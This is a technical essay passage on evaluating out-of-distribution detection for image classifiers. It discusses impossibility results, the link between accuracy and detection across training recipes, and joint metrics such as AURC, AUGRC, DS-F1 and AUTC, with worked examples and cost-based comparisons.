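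The record-based estimator did worse than the ID-only one on four of the five test sets when the record contained a collection of random images, but better on four of the five when the record matched the test. OOD images made up 90% of the mismatched record and only 10% of the matching one, so a few relevant outliers can evidently help more than many irrelevant ones.

The two halves of the table can be compared only roughly, because the ID-only results also changed between experiments, from 0.241 to 0.318 on textures. Mismatched outliers aren't always harmful. When the record contained images from OpenImages, a general photograph collection, the record-based estimator did better on two of the five sets, Places and resized LSUN.

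The impossibility theorem also applies to the ID-only estimators. Narasimhan and colleagues prove an upper bound on these estimators' excess risk, but the bound depends on how far the chosen score is from the true likelihood ratio. Measuring that distance requires knowing something about the OOD source.

Another approach is to add an "unseen" class during training. Li and colleagues conclude that this, like the other common remedies they examined, doesn't directly address whether an input comes from a different distribution. They cite Tajwar and colleagues (2021) for the point that developers might need to tailor detection to specific shifts.

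A fair test of a method that learns from outliers therefore needs at least three datasets: ID data, one set of outliers for training and tuning, and a different set for testing. If the two outlier sets come from the same source, the test measures how well the method recognises outliers like those it was trained on. That may be what the shelter needs if the same foxes return every night, but it is weak evidence of how well the method will work when the camera moves to another town.

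### Do the theorems describe photographs?

One objection to the theorems is that they cover sources nobody will meet, such as one that produces the same number every time. "Not learnable" means only that every algorithm fails for some source, so an algorithm could still do well on the sources that occur in practice. Fang and colleagues accept that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties.

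This reply is right that the theorems don't show that a detector will do badly on photographs of aeroplanes, and benchmark successes don't contradict the theorems. But anyone who relies on the unseen inputs having helpful properties has to say what those properties are. The most natural candidate is being far from the training data, but it isn't clear where to measure that distance.

Two photographs of one cat in different poses can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a cat and a fox in the same pose. A distance limit strict enough to exclude the fox would then make the detector reject most new photographs of cats. Distances between a network's features may work better, but only if the network has learned the relevant differences. The three-class network of Li and colleagues had not learned the differences between dogs and cats. A developer who knows that dogs may appear can more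 easily choose features that separate them from cats.

Defenders of the reply could add that all learning relies on assumptions. Ordinary classifiers also fail if later inputs differ from the training data. But a developer can use held-out photographs of cats and dogs to get a good estimate of a classifier's accuracy on further photographs from the same source. The developer can also use them to measure how many cats and dogs a detector rejects, but not how many aeroplanes it accepts. Measuring that requires some OOD inputs, or an assumption about them that the ID data can't confirm.

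A developer therefore needs some information about the unseen inputs, but not a complete list of them. A known gap or a relevant unlabelled record can be enough, though each supports a guarantee only for the sources it describes. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorems that researchers should design different algorithms for different scenarios and not expect one to work everywhere.

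## How should accuracy and detection be combined when classifiers differ?

A developer who knows roughly what out-of-distribution images to expect may still have to choose between two classifiers, one that labels cats and dogs more accurately and one that is better at rejecting aeroplanes. This problem arises when comparing different training methods, but not when comparing post-hoc scores on a single network, because those scores don't change the labels the network predicts.

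Yang and colleagues' definition requires that detection not harm accuracy. The table shows what we can and can't decide using that condition. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* reports these results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 in four ways, with MSP as the score each time. RegMixup adds blends of two images to the training data, SURE combines RegMixup with several other techniques, and SURE+ is the paper's own revision of SURE.

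| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| RegMixup | 79.4% | 81.1 | 76.7 |
| SURE | 80.6% | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 82.1 | 83.0 |

RegMixup, SURE and SURE+ are all more accurate than ordinary training, so they all meet the condition. SURE+ is best in every column, so it ranks first however the columns are weighted. But the condition doesn't determine whether SURE is better than ordinary training, because SURE gains about 3 points of accuracy and loses about 5 points of AUROC on far OOD inputs.

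The condition is very strict when a method lowers accuracy. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained G-ODIN, a network with a modified output layer, on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC on far OOD inputs was 85.7, compared with 77.8 for MSP on an ordinary network, but its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary network. Anyone who excludes G-ODIN for its lower accuracy is assuming that no gain in detection could make up for a loss of 2.8 points. The exclusion also depends on the baseline, because G-ODIN would pass if the developer's existing classifier were 74% accurate.

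### Do the two aims usually agree?

If more accurate classifiers always detected new classes better, the weighting of accuracy against detection would hardly matter. The best-known evidence for such a link comes from *Open-Set Recognition*, which trained a small network with three methods on standard datasets, each time holding back some classes as unknown. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95. Part of this correlation probably comes from differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easier than small photographs on both measures.

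The ImageNet results avoid that problem because every network has the same known classes. Across several types of network, the correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88 when the new classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but it had trained on some of the supposedly new classes.

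The paper's explanation relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so, for example, 80% of the labels it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. With unlimited data, the usual training loss leads to calibrated probabilities. A classifier with lower test error should therefore be closer to calibration, and its low confidence should be a better warning. But this calibration concerns only inputs from known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier of cats and dogs could still give every aeroplane a 0.99 probability of being a cat.

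The link also has an arithmetic cause. The usual AUROC includes misclassified ID inputs, whose MSP tends to be low. Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 against correctly classified ID inputs and 0.50 against misclassified ones. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% then raises the overall AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, although the score is no better at separating OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs.

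*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested the link between accuracy and OOD detection while changing only the training. The study ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD sets, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. It measured the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which compares the two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.38 for networks up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%, −0.082 for networks above it, and 0.04 for all the networks together.

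The rise comes mostly from networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which have low accuracy. The fall is very slight. Its p-value is tiny, but so can be that of a negligible correlation when there are thousands of combinations of network, detector and test set. So the result is better evidence that accuracy stops predicting detection performance than that the two conflict.

Detectors also varied widely around the average. As accuracy rose beyond the baseline, ReAct got clearly worse, while some other detectors hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to aggressive training techniques such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine training images. These techniques compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

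The two studies are compatible if the source of the extra accuracy matters. Within the ResNet family, networks that were better at one task were better at the other. Changing the recipe for one fixed network had no such dependable effect. (*Open-Set Recognition* did improve detection through longer training and more varied images, but on a small network that knew only 20 classes.)

OpenOOD v1.5 also shows that a more accurate classifier is not always better at detection. On ImageNet-200, training with RegMixup raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3% and MSP's AUROC on near OOD inputs from 83.3 to 84.1, but it lowered the AUROC of ASH, a score that modifies the features, from 82.4 to 79.4. On the full ImageNet, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer were about 5 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 but not clearly better at detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the existing scores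 suit ResNets better.

The comparison also included methods that change training to improve detection. Most of them lowered accuracy by less than one point, but a few lowered it much more. CSI had an accuracy of 61.6% on CIFAR-100, and UDG had 68.1% on ImageNet-200, where ordinary training reached 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, the best of these training methods beat every post-hoc method, by about 2 points of AUROC on near OOD inputs and 3 on far ones. On ImageNet, post-hoc scores on an ordinarily trained network detected OOD inputs best.

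A developer doesn't have to choose between accuracy and detection when one classifier is better at both. A classifier built on DINOv2's features was more accurate than an ordinary supervised one and beat it in every detection test that Zhang and colleagues ran. But a developer can't count on finding such a classifier, and in many of the other comparisons the most accurate classifier is not the best at detection.

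### What the joint measures assume

Several measures combine accuracy and detection, and each contains a rate of exchange between them. Suppose two systems with different classifiers each receive 100 photographs of cats and dogs and 100 of aeroplanes:

| Outcome | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs accepted with the correct label | 80 | 72 |
| Cats and dogs accepted with the wrong label | 6 | 4 |
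| Cats and dogs rejected | 14 | 24 |
| Aeroplanes accepted | 30 | 10 |

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed plotting the correct classification rate (CCR) against the false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold $\delta$ changes:

$$\text{CCR}(\delta) = P_{\text{in}}\big(\text{label correct and } S(x) \ge \delta\big), \qquad \text{FPR}(\delta) = P_{\text{out}}\big(S(x) \ge \delta\big)$$

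P has a CCR of 80% at an FPR of 30%, and Q has a CCR of 72% at an FPR of 10%. A fair comparison requires adjusting the thresholds until both systems accept the same share of aeroplanes. If P's CCR falls to 65% at an FPR of 10%, and Q's rises to 76% at an FPR of 30%, then Q is better for users who can tolerate an FPR of only 10%, and P is better for those who can tolerate 30%.

Fixing the FPR makes explicit what fraction of OOD inputs the user is willing to accept, and neither FPR nor CCR depends on the share of inputs that are OOD. But CCR treats rejecting Cat 2 and accepting it as a "dog" as equally bad, because neither gives a correct label.

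The area under the whole curve removes the need to choose an FPR. It equals the probability that a random ID input has the correct label and also scores higher than a random OOD input:

$$\text{area} = (1-e)\,A_{\text{OOD, correct}}$$

Here $e$ is the error rate on ID inputs, and $A_{\text{OOD, correct}}$ is the AUROC between OOD inputs and correctly labelled ID ones. Ranking systems by the area treats a classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 as equal to one with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90, since both have an area of 0.72. The area also gives FPRs above 50% as much weight as those below, although few users would run a system that accepts most aeroplanes.

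AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, can also cover both kinds of mistake. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* defines the selective risk on mixed data as

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{accepted ID errors} + \text{accepted OOD inputs}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}$$

and measures coverage as the share of ID inputs accepted. This sets the cost ratio $c$ to 1, because an accepted aeroplane counts the same as a mislabelled cat. It also takes the OOD share from the test set. In the six-photograph test, the risks at the four levels of ID coverage are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.4, so AURC is 0.225. If three copies of each aeroplane arrive in place of one, AURC rises to 0.31, even though the system treats every photograph exactly as before.

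*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed AUGRC, which divides accepted mistakes by all inputs, whereas AURC divides them by accepted inputs only. The difference is large when a mistake has a high score. Suppose a system makes one mistake on ten inputs. If the mistake has the highest score, AURC is 0.29 and AUGRC is 0.10. If it has the second-highest score, AURC is a third lower, at 0.19, and AUGRC is a tenth lower, at 0.09.

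For a large test set, AUGRC depends only on the share of failures $q$ and the AUROC $A$ between failures and correct outputs:

$$\text{AUGRC} = q(1-q)(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

If aeroplanes count as failures, $q$ includes them, so this measure also depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test set. It weights all failures equally, too. But unlike selective risk, the risk it averages never falls when a system accepts more inputs.

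### Two scores with two thresholds

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* argues that one score can't do both jobs well, and evaluates systems with two. A system accepts an input only if an OOD score $S_{\text{OOD}}$ and a confidence score $S_{\text{ID}}$ both reach their own thresholds. (The best rule in the third view instead adds the two risks together, so it can reject an input that would pass both thresholds.)

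The paper's double-scoring F1, or DS-F1, combines precision, the share of accepted inputs with correct labels, and recall, the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts with correct labels. It takes the best value over all pairs of thresholds:

$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}} \; \frac{2 \times \text{correct labels accepted}}{\text{all inputs accepted} + \text{all ID inputs}}$$

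DS-AURC does the same for the risk–coverage curve, using the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage.

The paper's main example compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, one with ordinary cross-entropy and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate, at 77.8% against 77.3%, and better at detecting handwritten digits with KLM, a score that compares the softmax probabilities with typical ones for each class. But it was worse at ranking its errors, with an AURC on ID images (multiplied by 1,000) of 68.7 against 61.6. The ordinary network did better on both joint measures, using KLM and MSP together.

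This shows that a joint measure can settle a disagreement between separate ones, but the verdict depends on the OOD score. These are the DS-F1 values, in percent, on the paper's full group of far OOD sets, with MSP as the confidence score:

| OOD score | Ordinary training | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| KLM | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| ViM | 58.9 | 56.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| OpenMax | 57.1 | 60.8 |

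CutMix is the better choice with nearest neighbours or OpenMax, and DS-AURC also ranks it higher. But ordinary training did best with every score on near OOD sets. The experiment therefore ranks complete systems, and is weaker evidence on whether CutMix is a good way to train.

Adding a second score helped more on far OOD inputs than on near ones. For the ordinary ResNet-18, using the best pair of scores instead of MSP alone raised F1 from 67.4 to 67.7 on the near sets and from 57.0 to 59.2 on the far sets. The table gives DS-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for three networks. DeiT-B and DINOv3 are transformers, and DINOv3 was pre-trained at a much larger scale.

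| Network and ID data | Near OOD: MSP alone / best pair | Far OOD: MSP alone / best pair |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 202.4 / 196.5 | 367.6 / 313.1 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 241.4 / 226.2 | 98.1 / 77.3 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | 168.3 / 146.4 | 48.1 / 39.3 |

The gain on near OOD inputs is 3% for the ResNet-18 but 13% for DINOv3, so the paper's conclusion that OOD scores add little for such inputs may not hold for the strongest networks. All these gains are somewhat inflated because they come from choosing the best pair after seeing the results.

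Two thresholds can never do worse than one under these measures, which is a more basic reason for caution. Setting one threshold low enough to accept everything recovers the single-score system, so the maximum over pairs of thresholds is at least as high as the maximum for a single threshold. Both measures use thresholds selected on the test data, which isn't possible for a deployed system.

One experiment in the paper measures what this costs. It chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 images and CIFAR-10 as sample OOD data, then kept them for a test against handwritten digits:

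| System | F1 with thresholds chosen beforehand | F1 with the best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still beats using ReAct alone by 1.1 points. But the pair loses 5.9 points because its thresholds came from different OOD data, and DS-F1 doesn't capture this loss, which is several times larger than the improvement it measures.

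DS-F1 also depends on the test mixture. With equal numbers of ID and OOD photographs, the outcomes for systems P and Q give F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.77, so Q is better. If only 10 aeroplanes arrive for every 100 cats and dogs, and the systems accept the same shares as before, the scores are 0.85 and 0.81, and P is better. (DS-F1 would also readjust the thresholds for each mixture, which could change the figures.)

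Its implied costs are unusual too. If $F$ is the best F1 that a system can reach, the thresholds that reach it also maximise

$$(2-F) \times \text{correct labels accepted} \; - \; F \times \text{mistakes accepted}$$

When $F$ is about 0.67, as it is for the ResNet-18, losing a correct label counts twice as much as accepting a mistake. The system should therefore act on a label that has only a 34% chance of being right. That threshold might suit someone searching a photo library, but it seems too low for a surgical robot. The weights also change with $F$, so two classifiers with different scores have made different trade-offs between these errors.

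### What AUROC hides about thresholds

The difficulty with thresholds also affects comparisons that use AUROC alone. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, illustrate this with two imaginary detectors. One has an AUROC of 99.0% and the other 98.5%, but the second separates ID and OOD scores more clearly. They argue that the second may be preferable in practice because a slightly misplaced threshold would cause fewer errors.

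They propose a measure called AUTC, the area under the threshold curve. For scores between 0 and 1, it averages the share of ID inputs rejected over all thresholds, does the same for the share of OOD inputs accepted, and takes the mean of the two. With higher scores for ID inputs, this simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (\text{mean ID score} - \text{mean OOD score})\big]$$

A lower AUTC is better. If every cat and dog scores 0.51 and every aeroplane scores 0.49, AUROC is perfect but AUTC is 0.49. If the scores are instead 0.9 and 0.1, AUROC is still perfect and AUTC drops to 0.1.

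A weakness of AUTC is that a developer could improve it without changing any decision, by stretching the scores of 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.9 and 0.1 and moving the threshold to match. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations and that it weighs both kinds of mistake equally. They recommend also reporting results at a fixed threshold.

The test with a fixed threshold is more convincing than the new measure. It compared ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to be less certain about inputs far from its training data. Both systems were trained on CIFAR-10, and each used one threshold, set to reject 5% of CIFAR-10 images.

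| OOD images | ODIN: AUROC / accepted | SNGP: AUROC / accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1 / 4.3% | 97.4 / 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9 / 11.4% | 99.1 / 5.0% |
| House numbers | 89.9 / 50.9% | 99.1 / 5.0% |

At this threshold, the system accepts half of the house numbers, despite ODIN's AUROC of 89.9 on them. A separate threshold for house numbers would reduce that to 18.5%, but the system would then reject 18.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Benchmarks that choose a new threshold for each OOD set don't show this difference, and neither does DS-F1.

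### One number or the whole trade-off?

A single number for accuracy and detection is useful in practice. OpenOOD v1.5 covers 40 methods on several benchmarks, which is too many sets of curves to compare by eye. Agreeing on a measure in advance also makes it harder for researchers to report only the result that favours their own method. A joint number is better than a detection score alone, which could rank a system highly even if it labels cats and dogs badly.

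But a single number can give the wrong answer for a particular user, even when it includes both aims. Let an accepted ID error cost 1, a rejected ID input cost $r$ and an accepted OOD input cost $c$. With $w = \pi c/(1-\pi)$, the costs per 100 ID inputs are

$$\text{P: } 14r + 6 + 30w \qquad\qquad \text{Q: } 24r + 4 + 10w$$

P is better when $w$ is below $0.5r - 0.1$. If $r$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 5, this requires an OOD share below about 3%. If $r$ is below 0.2, Q is better at any share. With 10 aeroplanes for every 100 cats and dogs (an OOD share of 9%), P has the higher F1, but Q is better for a user with $r = 0.5$ and $c = 5$.

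$r$ cancels out of the comparison when two systems share a classifier and reject the same number of ID inputs, but it remains here because P and Q reject different numbers. A user who compares classifiers therefore has to decide how heavily to penalize a rejection, and many OOD papers don't state this penalty.

The four counts in the table for P and Q are enough for this calculation, provided that the OOD inputs resemble the user's. It would help if researchers published these counts for each OOD set at several thresholds, chosen without using the test's OOD images. They could add a joint score for quick comparison and state its cost ratio and OOD share. Readers could then discard any system that another beats on every measure, as SURE+ beats ordinary training in the first table, and apply their own costs to the rest.
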